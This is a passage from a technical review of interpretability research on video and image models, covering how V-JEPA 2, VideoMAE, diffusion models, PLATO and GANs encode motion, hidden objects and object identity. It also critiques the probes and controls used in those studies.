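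The argument does not apply to models that encode several frames together, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, even a single patch covers two consecutive frames. V-JEPA 2 turns a 16-frame clip into 8 time steps of 196 patches, or 1,568 vectors, and attention combines information across them. The clips of the ball moving left and right are different inputs, so the encoder can give them different vectors. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so in a usable form.

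### Speed, direction and acceleration in V-JEPA 2

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rendered videos of a single ball seen from above. The ball moved in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination, which gave 392 videos of 16 frames each. In another 280 videos, the ball started from rest and accelerated steadily.

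They averaged the patch vectors at each layer and trained linear probes on the result. Each probe therefore predicts a property of the whole clip, but this also describes the ball's state because nothing else moves. The direction probes predict sin θ and cos θ, so that 359° and 1° count as almost the same direction.

Speed and the size of the acceleration were decodable from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably decodable only about a third of the way through the network, where its R² rose towards 0.97. Speed and direction therefore reach the second grade in these single-ball scenes.

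In the large version of V-JEPA 2, the representation of motion direction changed between layers 7 and 8. In earlier layers, signals about direction depended on where in the picture they occurred. In later layers, many individual patches contained enough information to recover the direction, and probes trained on one half of the picture began to work on the other half.

Joseph and colleagues report no probe for position. Position alone cannot explain an R² of 0.97, but it could explain a modest score in an early layer, because a ball moving right will, on average, be further right than one moving left. With these speeds and starting positions, a linear probe given only the ball's average position could explain about a third of the variance in direction, provided the ball stayed in view.

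The acceleration result has a similar limitation. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not derive acceleration from velocity, because both become decodable at the same stage. But every accelerating ball starts from rest and accelerates for the same time T, so its average speed is

v̄ = aT/2

In these videos, average speed is exactly proportional to acceleration. A probe for acceleration could be reading average speed instead, so the experiment cannot show that the network represents the two separately.

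Comparing V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE V2, which predicts pixels, helps show whether these results depend on predicting features. Probes trained to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones improved sharply about a third of the way through the network in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE V2. Smaller versions of VideoMAE V2 did not show this change reliably. Joseph and colleagues suggest that model size, data or training objective could explain the difference. Predicting pixels can evidently lead to the same kind of change, though perhaps less easily.

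They also found that individual units in V-JEPA 2 respond most strongly to particular directions of motion and together cover the full circle, like direction-sensitive neurons in the primate visual cortex. This is a form of convergence between very different learners in how they represent motion rather than objects.

### Separate motions for separate objects

A clip with one ball cannot test binding, because it contains only one motion. Binding becomes a concern in scenes with several objects, because direction information is spread across many patches and a patch's location may no longer indicate which object's motion it encodes.

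Joseph and colleagues came closer to testing binding with CLEVRER, a set of rendered videos in which objects like those in CLEVR move and collide. They trained a separate probe to read the velocity of each of 48 kinds of object, such as a red metal cube. Accuracy rose at about the same depth as in the single-ball videos but was far lower overall. The R² reached roughly 0.35 at best for individual objects and about 0.2 when averaged by shape.

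Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that the same transition occurs in scenes with several objects. The result is much weaker evidence for separation, the third grade, because a probe could achieve part of its above-zero score by learning how objects in a clip usually move. Averaging the patch vectors may also have discarded the information about which motion belonged to which place. A probe on the patches that cover the red cube would test separation more directly.

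### Interventions on attention and direction

To find out how V-JEPA 2 computes direction, Joseph and colleagues prevented patches from attending to nearby patches or moments in the layers around the transition. They then measured how well probes could recover three kinds of information. The ImageNet column shows whether the change damaged recognition of still images.

| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible clip | ImageNet |
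|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in space and time (3 patches, 1 time step) | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The last intervention made direction almost impossible to recover but hardly affected ImageNet accuracy, so the network probably computes direction by comparing nearby places and moments. Removing attention within three time steps reduced accuracy at judging whether a clip was possible almost to chance (50%), but direction remained fairly easy to recover. Information about direction and information about possibility therefore depend on partly different computations. The probes for them also used parts of the representation that overlapped no more than random parts would.

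Joseph and colleagues then tried to change the encoded direction. They trained a probe, removed the part of the representation it used, and repeated this on what was left. They could still decode direction after dozens of rounds. They used these probes to edit test clips so that every ball appeared to move at 90°.

A new probe, trained separately on unedited test clips, measured the effect of the edits. Before editing, its readings were on average 82.9° from the target direction. The difference fell to 11.9° with edits based on 20 probes, but stayed above 50° with edits based on five or fewer. Direction is therefore encoded redundantly across many dimensions.

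This intervention does not reach the fourth grade, use by the model. Joseph and colleagues show that it changes another probe's output, but they do not show that V-JEPA 2 then predicts a different future. A researcher could test this by giving the edited vectors to the model's existing predictor and checking whether it predicts features of a ball further along the new path.

### How much depends on the probe

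*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) compared V-JEPA, VideoMAE and LTX-Video. Its probes predicted whether an entire clip was physically plausible, so the results do not show whether a model encodes the position or motion of any particular object.

Punzo and colleagues used two sets of clips. IntPhys2 consists of rendered scenes, each with two possible and two impossible clips. A probe gets a scene right only if it ranks both possible clips above both impossible ones, which random scores would do 17% of the time. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), whose videos they describe as more natural, contains pairs of similar videos with opposite answers. The probe has to get both answers in a pair right, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

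Punzo and colleagues trained three types of probe on frozen models. The linear probe and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has hidden layers, receive the average of all the patch vectors. The temporal attentive probe receives the patch vectors separately and combines them with two attention layers. For each model and probe, the table shows the score at the layer where that probe did best.

| Model | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attentive |
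|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% | 51.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% | 49.7% | 45.1% | 48.4% |

The choice of probe can reverse the ranking. On MVP, LTX-Video scores highest with a linear probe and lowest with an attentive one. The IntPhys2 scores are also imprecise, because the test set has only 51 scenes and each one changes a score by about 2 percentage points.

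A larger probe may score higher because of information in the model or because of the probe's own computation. For V-JEPA on MVP, at least part of the gain comes from the model. The MLP scores 40 points higher than the linear probe on the same averaged vector, so that vector must contain much more information than a linear probe can extract. VideoMAE's largest gain comes from the attentive probe, which can compare patches across time, so the model may supply little more than what is in each location, and the probe may do the tracking.

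Punzo and colleagues tried to rule out an overly powerful probe by scrambling its training labels. The attentive probe's accuracy on single clips then fell to about chance. But any probe trained on scrambled labels and tested on real ones should fail, however powerful it is. In Hewitt and Liang's control, by contrast, the arbitrary labels follow a rule that the probe can learn and apply in the test. A better check would be to train the attentive probe on raw pixels or on an untrained video network, but Punzo and colleagues report neither.

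Punzo and colleagues ran two other controls to test whether the probes relied on motion. They left the trained probes unchanged and gave the models either the same frames in random order or one frame repeated throughout the clip. The table shows the effect on the attentive probe's MVP scores, from a single training run.

| Model | Original clip | Shuffled frames | One repeated frame |
|---|---|---|---|
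| V-JEPA | 95.1% | 72.1% | 10.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 21.5% |
| VideoMAE | 92.0% | 69.8% | 16.5% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 91.1% | 56.7% | 14.7% |
| LTX-Video | 84.2% | 35.0% | 9.8% |

The low scores with one repeated frame show that appearance alone is not enough. These scores can fall below 25% because the videos in a pair look alike, so a probe given only one frame of each tends to produce the same answer for both, and one of those answers is wrong.

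The shuffled scores are harder to interpret. V-JEPA still gets 72.1% of the pairs right, so a large part of its score does not require the correct order. On IntPhys2, shuffling did not change V-JEPA 2.1's score with an attentive probe. Frames in any order can still reveal, for example, that an object has changed shape. But shuffling may lower the scores partly because neither the model nor the probe has seen such jumpy videos before. Training new probes on shuffled clips would help separate these effects.

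These results establish the first grade for the plausibility of a whole clip. They are only indirect evidence about objects, because a plausibility probe might use the path of a particular ball or react to any abrupt change in the picture. *What, Where, and How* (2026) averages patch vectors over space and time before training linear probes on video models, so its results show what is easy to read from the clip as a whole but not which object a property belongs to.

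### Motion inside video diffusion models

LTX-Video's low scores with the attentive probe may not apply to diffusion models in general. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested LTX-Video and two other diffusion models, WAN and CogVideoX, and found that probes on them judged plausibility at least as well as probes on dedicated encoders such as V-JEPA. It ran the sampling process in reverse and read the models' internal states along the recovered path, whereas Punzo and colleagues probed LTX-Video at ten fixed noise levels.

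In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) examined physical quantities instead of overall plausibility. They added different amounts of noise to simulated videos with known physics, ran each through a frozen diffusion model once, and trained linear probes on both the noisy input and the model's activations. At high noise levels, they could read direction from the activations well before they could read it from the input. Punzo and colleagues' study lacks this kind of baseline comparison with the input.

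The noisy input must already have contained clues about the direction, but the network made them easier to read, which is good evidence for the second grade. Kneifl and colleagues also changed the model's output by adding some of the probes' directions to the activations. This goes further than the experiment on V-JEPA 2, where the edit changed only another probe's reading.

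## Video predictors and objects that go out of sight

While a ball is in view, the current frame shows where it is. Once the ball rolls behind a screen, the current frame looks the same whether or not the ball is still there, so any information about the ball has to come from earlier frames.

Probes can miss this difference if the model encodes a whole clip at once, as V-JEPA 2 does. The clip includes the frames in which the ball was visible, so the input still contains the answer. A harder test is to check what the model predicts for the hidden region, or for the moment when the object should reappear.

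In violation-of-expectation tests, developmental psychologists show infants a possible event and a matching impossible one, and compare how long the infants look at each. The version for models uses prediction error instead of looking time.

### PLATO and a model without object structure

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) adapted such experiments to rendered videos. In their continuity test, a ball rolls behind two pillars in turn and normally appears in the gap between them. In one impossible version, it disappears behind the first pillar and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap.

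Each test case has two possible and two impossible videos, and a model is right if its total error is higher on the impossible ones. The impossible videos are spliced from the frames of the possible ones, so both kinds contain the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A model that only compares one frame with the next therefore can't tell them apart.

The PLATO model has eight slots of 16 numbers each and predicts each object's vector in the next frame. The stronger of two comparison models describes the whole scene with one vector of 128 numbers, and its predictor has about four million more weights than PLATO's. Both learned from 300,000 rendered videos that did not include the test events. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

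| Concept | PLATO | Single vector |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects do not jump | 89.1% | 71% |
| Directional inertia: objects do not turn without a cause | 72.7% | 69% |
| Persistence: objects do not vanish | 67.8% | 51% |
| Solidity: objects do not pass through each other | 71.9% | 50% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep their shape and colour | 65.6% | 49.3% |

The single-vector model's score for inertia varied so much across five training runs that it was not reliably above chance. Piloto and colleagues conclude that learning these concepts depends critically on object-level representations. But PLATO, unlike the single-vector model, also received the true outline of every visible object and a label that tracked the object from frame to frame. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of object structure from the effect of this extra information. The outlines and labels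 were not enough by themselves, since PLATO showed no effect before its predictor was trained.

In earlier, informal experiments, the gap between the two kinds of model was much smaller when the training videos resembled the test events. Object structure may mainly have helped the model generalise.

### Prediction error in V-JEPA

V-JEPA has no slots, and it learned from filmed videos without outlines or labels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested it without further training. Its encoder E processes the first frames of a clip, and its predictor P predicts the features of the frames that follow. The error is

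S = ‖P(E(past)) − E′(future)‖₁

where E′(future) contains the features that a running-average copy of the encoder gives the later frames when it processes the full clip. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Garrido and colleagues averaged S over each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average.

The largest V-JEPA model was right for 98% of pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. These benchmarks cover several physical concepts. For object permanence alone, the table compares five training runs of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks.

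| Benchmark | Videos | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Rendered | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | Rendered | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel-lab | Filmed | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on collisions or solidity. VideoMAE V2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks overall, but it was also trained on different videos. Training videos made a large difference to V-JEPA's results. It scored close to chance on IntPhys when trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, while 128 hours of tutorial videos were enough for it to score more than 70%.

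These results contradict the view that a model needs built-in object structure to pass such tests. They are weaker evidence that V-JEPA represents hidden objects, because some violations happen in plain view. With matched pairs from the IntPhys test set, the largest model's error rate was below 1% whether or not a screen hid the violation. V-JEPA made more errors when the videos were unmatched. It ranked a possible video as more surprising than an impossible one 8.0% of the time when an object vanished in view, and 28.1% of the time when it vanished behind a screen. For continuity violations, the error rate was 7.8% in view and 43.9% behind a screen, where chance is 50%. People also made more errors on hidden violations, with their error rate for continuity rising from 28% to 47%.

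Garrido and colleagues also noticed that V-JEPA often did better with two context frames than with many. With two frames, the model can predict a visible ball's path far into the future, but if the ball is already hidden, it has no earlier view of the ball to use. They suggested that V-JEPA might struggle to predict that a ball shown early in the context and then hidden would reappear, but they did not test this.

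### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2, which learned from filmed videos. They rendered pairs of videos in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. At a certain frame, the ball vanishes in one video and keeps moving in the other. The videos are identical before that frame and afterwards differ only in the band along the ball's path. In a second version, the ball stops before that frame, so predicting its position requires no extrapolation.

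No screen covers the ball in this test. Instead, Xie and Alanwar remove the band's patch vectors from the encoder's input from the event onwards, and the frozen predictor has to fill them in. They compare its prediction ẑ with the vectors that the encoder gives the same region when it sees each complete video, z_present and z_absent. The prediction counts as "present" if it is closer to z_present. They also report how much closer:

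e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

The value of e is 1 if the prediction equals z_present, −1 if it equals z_absent, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

If a predictor fills the band with background, its output will be closer to z_absent, so 50% is not the right baseline for a model without memory. The main control therefore uses the same mask on scenes where the ball was never drawn. Another comparison uses vectors copied from the encoder when the ball was last visible. Each figure below is the share of 60 scenes read as "present". The columns show the time since the ball was last visible, in steps of two frames. V-JEPA 2 comes in large (ViT-L), huge (ViT-H) and giant (ViT-g) versions.

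| Model and scene | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, moving ball | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ViT-H, moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| ViT-g, moving ball | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| ViT-H, control for moving ball | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ViT-H, stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| ViT-H, control for stationary ball | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

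All three versions lost a moving ball almost immediately. For a stationary ball, predictions from 0.53 seconds onwards were closer to "present" in an average of 41% of scenes for ViT-H, 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. Copying the last view would have given 97% to 98%.

### A trace of the missing ball

A reading of "absent" does not mean that the predictor has no information about the ball. V-JEPA 2 learned by minimising absolute error, which favours the more likely of two outcomes. Suppose one number in a patch vector should be 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it is not, and the probability that it is there is p. The expected error of predicting c, between 0 and 1, is

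p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

If p is below ½, this is smallest when c = 0. A perfect predictor that gave the ball a 40% chance of still being there would therefore predict an empty background. Uncertainty about the ball's speed could have the same effect, because the ball could be in any of several patches, each with a probability below ½.

The distances do show a trace of the ball. At 0.27 seconds, e for a moving ball was −0.030 in ViT-H and −0.094 in the control. Both values are on the "absent" side, but ViT-H's only slightly. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction had moved along the line from z_absent (0) to z_present (1).

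| ViT-H, time hidden | Prediction | Ball never shown | Copy of last view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, 0.53 s | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Moving ball, 2.93 s | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Ball in a moving box, 0.53 s | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Ball in a moving box, 2.93 s | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

When the ball instead left the frame just as the band was masked, the measure stayed close to the control. The trace is therefore specific to a ball that should still be in the band, rather than to any ball that appeared earlier. It fades slowly, but it is too weak to make the prediction look like a scene with a ball. Xie and Alanwar say they have not established how either measure corresponds to the probability a model assigns to the ball.

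### The encoder and the predictor

When the encoder receives the complete video, a linear probe on its vectors detects a visible ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball's radius is 4 pixels.

In another set of scenes, the ball really is out of sight, because an opaque box closes over it and moves along. For 3.5 seconds after the event, a linear probe on the box's patch vectors detected whether a ball was inside with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. A hidden ball's presence therefore reaches the second grade of evidence in the encoder. This result does not show that the encoder can retain the information from one clip to the next, because attention gives it access to the earlier frames of the same clip.

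The predictor had access to the same frames. When the box opened after 0.53 seconds, its prediction for the inside of the box was closer to "present" in only 5% of scenes, and when the box opened after two seconds, in none. The encoder's own probe, applied to the predictor's output, detected a ball in 2% of scenes at 0.53 seconds and in none afterwards, so the gap does not come only from using a trained probe on one network and a distance measure on the other.

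A new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished these scenes from the controls almost perfectly. The output therefore still contains information about what happened earlier, but not in the form that the encoder uses for a visible ball. The ball's presence in the box is easy to decode from both networks, but the predictor hardly uses this information to predict a ball, so the result falls short of the fourth grade.

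### Results with less of the frame visible

During training, V-JEPA 2's masks hide about 90% of the frame and cover the same regions throughout the clip. In the main test, the mask leaves most of the frame visible and begins only at the event, so the test might underestimate the model.

Xie and Alanwar therefore let the ball roll into a region that was masked in every frame, after it had been visible for 2.1 seconds. One step after it entered, the ball was read as "present" in 8% of scenes for ViT-L, 52% for ViT-H and 33% for ViT-g, and the share never rose above 30% for any of them after that. They then also hid a random 90% of the rest of the frame, but left the ball's approach visible. The ball still stopped being read as "present" for ViT-L and ViT-g. For ViT-H, it was read as "present" in at least 87% of scenes until 1.07 seconds after it entered the masked region, compared with 2% in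 the control after the first step.

ViT-H can use the ball's past, at least when it has little other information. One explanation is that the predictor normally fills a gap from neighbouring patches at the same moment. In another test, the band became visible again in the last four frames, with the ball in it. This raised the share read as "present" only in the step immediately before the band reappeared, from 0.00 to 0.15. Xie and Alanwar treat the explanation as a hypothesis because other changes to the training also affected how long a model retained information about the ball.

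After another 16,000 training steps on filmed videos, again with masks that covered the same region throughout, ViT-L kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost most stationary ones. When training also included masks that began partway through the clip, the model kept every stationary ball but usually predicted that a moving ball had stopped where it was last visible. A model that predicts features can therefore keep hidden objects, but the training videos and masks affect what it learns about them.

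### Training on containers

Xie and Alanwar also trained the predictor on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens, leaving the encoder unchanged. After 3,000 steps, the share of scenes in which ViT-H predicted a ball in a moving box rose from 0.05 or less to 1.00, however long the box had been closed. The share stayed at 0.00 when the box had never contained a ball. A high score was expected because the training and test scenes came from the same program. With natural backgrounds, the share was between 0.85 and 0.97.

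The same training raised ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys, which Xie and Alanwar call IntPhys-2019, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Control training without the container task raised the score just as much, so the gain does not show that the benchmark measures object permanence. Objects moved normally in one control, nothing moved in another, and every object jumped to a random position in each frame in a third.

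| Training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest error over several context lengths | Moving ball read as present at 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | Not reported |
| Moving objects | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Stationary objects | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Objects at random positions | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

None of the three controls taught the model to keep a ball in a closed box, where the share never exceeded 0.30. With two context frames, training on stationary objects improved the IntPhys score almost as much as training on moving ones, but it helped far less with a hidden moving ball. Even training on objects that jumped at random raised the score by 4.5 points, so part of the gain probably comes from familiarity with simple rendered scenes.

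Another experiment showed the difference between the two abilities more clearly. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to filmed videos of hands opening and closing, and trained the encoder and predictor to keep track of it. In eight new events, the models correctly predicted the coin whenever the hand had closed on it, and no coin when it had been removed or never shown. Yet the models from two training runs scored 27.2% and 30.6% on IntPhys, well below chance.

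An improvement on IntPhys is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned object permanence. This does not invalidate V-JEPA's original result, which came from a different model and scoring procedure. Xie and Alanwar's implementation of the lowest-error rule does not reproduce the published V-JEPA scores. It gave ViT-H 70.0%, much lower than Garrido and colleagues had reported for V-JEPA.

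Xie and Alanwar's own hidden-ball test has a similar weakness. After training on objects that jumped at random, the model still predicted a moving ball in 95% of scenes at 0.53 seconds, although that training had not rewarded it for following an object. They acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish learned object permanence from adaptation to the rendered scenes or from copying what was last visible.

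### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Xie and Alanwar tested VideoMAE by comparing its filled-in pixels with the actual pixels of each video. The large version reconstructed a hidden ball for about 0.3 seconds when the ball's radius was 32 pixels, but it mostly failed with smaller balls. The base versions retained almost nothing of the hidden ball.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a video model from NVIDIA, converts video into tokens and predicts the next one, so it only ever uses the past. Here the test was whether a ball in a box made the model assign a higher probability to tokens that show the ball when the box opens. For each scene, they computed

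M = log p(ball) − log p(no ball)

and subtracted the value of M for a control scene. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Relative to a control in which the ball left the frame, a stationary box that had been closed for 1.07 seconds gave +20.7 nats, with a positive result in 97% of scenes. A moving box gave −2.7, which is not clearly different from zero.

Cosmos predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, but not specifically inside the moving box. Using a scene that never contained a ball as the only control would have hidden this, because the moving box gave +20.1 nats by that comparison, which would have looked like a success. The test used 30 scenes at a lower resolution than the model's training videos.

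### The direction of an unseen object

Objects also go out of sight when the camera turns away. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, using footage of real rooms in which only the camera moves. They froze ten models and trained probes to predict the direction of an object that had left the view. Each probe received the model's representation of the clip and a vector for the object, taken from frames that showed it.

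A random guess would be wrong by 90° on average. Fast3R, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images, had the lowest average error, 32.8°, though its training data included some of the test rooms. VideoMAE's error was 36.5°, V-JEPA 2's was 45.3° and DINOv2's was 65.4°. The video generators Wan and CogVideoX had errors of 62.4° and 70.6°.

The error can be low even if a model did not keep track of the object, because the current view and the object's vector may be enough for a good guess. To measure how much the earlier frames had helped, Yin and colleagues gave the trained probes only the current frame and the object's vector.

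| Model | Reduction in error from earlier frames | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 10.3° | 3.5° to 16.8° |
| Wan | 10.0° | 3.4° to 16.7° |
| VideoMAE | 2.1° | −6.1° to 10.0° |
| CogVideoX | −3.4° | −9.4° to 2.4° |

V-JEPA 2 and Wan therefore reach at least the first grade for an unseen object's direction, while VideoMAE's good score may not depend on earlier frames at all. The probes were trained only on full clips, so some of the benefit of earlier frames could come from the probes' lack of training on single frames. Shuffling the earlier frames made almost no difference, which suggests that the probes used the content of those frames rather than their order.

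The results for V-JEPA 2 agree with those of Xie and Alanwar in two ways. Both studies recovered information about unseen objects from the encoder's representation of a clip. Both also found that a probe trained on the encoder's vectors works badly on the predictor's output, although a new probe can recover some of the information. Yin and colleagues found the second result for scene depth rather than hidden objects. Their depth probe's average error rose from 0.182 on real features to 0.246 on predicted ones, and retraining the probe reduced it to 0.223. A guess based on the typical layout of a room had an error of 0.241.

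VideoMAE kept almost nothing of a hidden ball in one study but came second at predicting an unseen object's direction in another. These results are largely compatible, because earlier frames gave no measurable benefit in the direction task. The tasks also differ in that one tests the pixels that VideoMAE's decoder fills in, while the other tests its encoder.

### Slots and hidden objects

Models with slots can lose track of hidden objects too. Slot Attention rescales each slot's attention weights to add up to 1 across the patches, so a slot whose object has disappeared still receives a full update from whatever is visible in its place.

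Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, measured how often a reappearing object returned to its original slot in rendered videos where cones cover other objects and sometimes carry them along. This happened after 32% of occlusions in SlotContrast, a slot model for video, and after 86% in their own model, iSEE. iSEE stops updating a slot's record of an object's appearance when the attention from the object's last known location falls far below its earlier peak, and it continues to estimate the hidden object's position separately. iSEE learned without labels, but its designers supplied the rule for when to stop updating.

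## Objects inside image generators

When Joseph and colleagues edited V-JEPA 2's representation, they measured the effect with another probe. An image generator allows a more direct test, because a researcher can change some of its internal numbers, let it finish the picture and see whether only one object changes.

### How generators make a picture

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator D receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. In the original version, D learns to increase the following quantity and G learns to reduce it, where x is a real image:

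V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

If the discriminator D outputs 0.9 for a real image and 0.2 for a generated one, the value function V is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2) ≈ −0.33. If the generator G improves until D outputs 0.5 for both, V falls to −1.39. A probe can take the latent vector z or the output of any layer of G as input. An ordinary GAN has no encoder to map real images to z, so researchers usually generate images and label them afterwards.

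A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, works on images that a VAE has compressed. Training mixes a compressed image u with random noise ε to give uₜ = αₜu + σₜε, where αₜ and σₜ set the proportions at step t. The network receives uₜ, the step and a caption, and learns to predict ε. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. The VAE's decoder then turns the result into pixels. Because the network runs at every step, a researcher has to choose a step as well as a layer to probe.

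### A GAN built from object components

The design of a GAN with a single vector z does not assign any part of z to one object. *Investigating Object Compositionality in Generative Adversarial Networks* (van Steenkiste, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary GANs with k-GAN, a version that has k copies of one generator. The copies share their weights, and each turns its own random vector into part of the picture, which makes k-GAN a slot model. In some versions, an attention stage first lets the vectors influence each other, and a separate generator draws the background.

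Each copy outputs an image xᵢ and an opacity αᵢ for every pixel. With two copies and a background x_b, the final picture is

x = α₁x₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂x₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)x_b

so the first copy's object is always in front.

A program assembled the images in all five datasets. Three of the datasets show three handwritten digits at random positions. In the first, the digits are independent; in the second, all three are the same numeral; and in the third, one is red, one green and one blue. The fourth dataset puts the coloured digits on small photographs, and the fifth is CLEVR.

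k-GAN learned to draw separate digits with separate copies, without labels. To check this, van Steenkiste and colleagues used each copy's output as an outline and trained another network to find those outlines. They then tested that network on real images from the datasets. The table compares its agreement with the true outlines, where 1 is perfect, with that of a network trained on the true outlines.

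| Dataset | Trained on true outlines | Trained on k-GAN's outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Independent digits | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Three of the same digit | 0.911 | 0.903 |
| Red, green and blue digits | 0.928 | 0.955 |
| Coloured digits on photographs | 0.950 | 0.814 |

They did not report this test for CLEVR, where scenes often had more objects than k-GAN had copies. One copy would then draw a group of up to three objects. Some objects also seemed to float, because the fixed order can put a distant object in front of a nearer one.

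Van Steenkiste and colleagues gradually changed the random vector of an ordinary GAN, which has no slots, and the whole scene changed. When they did the same to one of k-GAN's random vectors, only the green digit changed. They conclude that the ordinary GAN entangles information about different objects.

A GAN could keep objects separate and still fail this test. If its vector stores sums and differences of two digits' descriptions, like the mixed code in the earlier autoencoder example, a step in a random direction changes both digits, but a step in the right direction changes only one. Van Steenkiste and colleagues did not search for such directions, so their result leaves open whether the ordinary GAN keeps digits separate. k-GAN's result meets the third grade of evidence for digits and partly supports the fourth, but its designers supplied the separate vectors.

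Image quality does not settle the question either. People generally preferred k-GAN's pictures, but the usual automatic score, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, showed mostly small differences and no advantage for k-GAN on CLEVR. The score also hardly depends on whether a picture has the right number of objects. On the independent digits, the best score went to a version with four generator copies that could not influence each other. If each copy draws either one digit or none, such a model can draw the correct number of digits, three, at most 42% of the time, since 4 × (3/4)³ × (1/4) ≈ 0.42.

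### Units for trees and doors

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for object information inside GANs without slots, trained on photographs of churches, kitchens and other scenes. They point out that a layer's output certainly contains information about every visible object, because the remaining layers generate the image from it. These GANs therefore meet the first grade automatically, so the researchers asked how the network encodes the information.

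These GANs are convolutional, so each unit in a layer produces a map with one number per location. Bau and colleagues enlarged a unit's map to the size of the picture and marked the places where it exceeded a threshold. They used a separate network, trained on labelled photographs, to mark the regions of the picture showing each kind of object. The match score was the area where the unit's regions and the object's regions overlapped, divided by the total area they covered together. One unit in a dining-room GAN matched tables with a score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers, while units in late layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

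Bau and colleagues tested whether the match between units and objects was more than a correlation by setting groups of units to zero and generating the image again. In a GAN that generates conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Switching off the units matched to tables or chairs shrank those objects but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN had learned to treat tables and chairs as essential to a conference room.

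Switching on 20 door units at a single location in pictures of churches made doors appear on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, but not in the sky or on trees. Each new door had a size, orientation and style that suited its building.

The GAN therefore uses these units to draw kinds of object, but a unit for doors does not represent an individual door. If a church has two doors, the same units are active at both, and switching them off everywhere affects both. A researcher can restrict the change to one door's location, but then the location distinguishes the doors, much as in what Greff and colleagues call spatial slots. Two overlapping people would be hard to separate this way. The units also do not encode a particular door's colour or material, since the same intervention produced different doors in different places. The results reach the fourth grade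 for classes of object, but the experiments did not test binding.

### Foreground and depth in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether Stable Diffusion represents the layout of a scene while it is still removing noise. The model had learned from captioned images from the web, without depth information.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, using 15 steps for each. Generated pictures don't come with a list of objects, so they used one existing network to mark the most noticeable, or salient, object in each picture and another to estimate depth. After removing unsuitable pictures, they had 246 to train probes and 371 to test them.

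A linear probe predicted from the network's activations whether each location in the final picture would belong to the salient object or the background. The probe used the same weights at every location. A second linear probe predicted depth.

The Dice coefficient measures how well the predicted region A matches the labelled region B:

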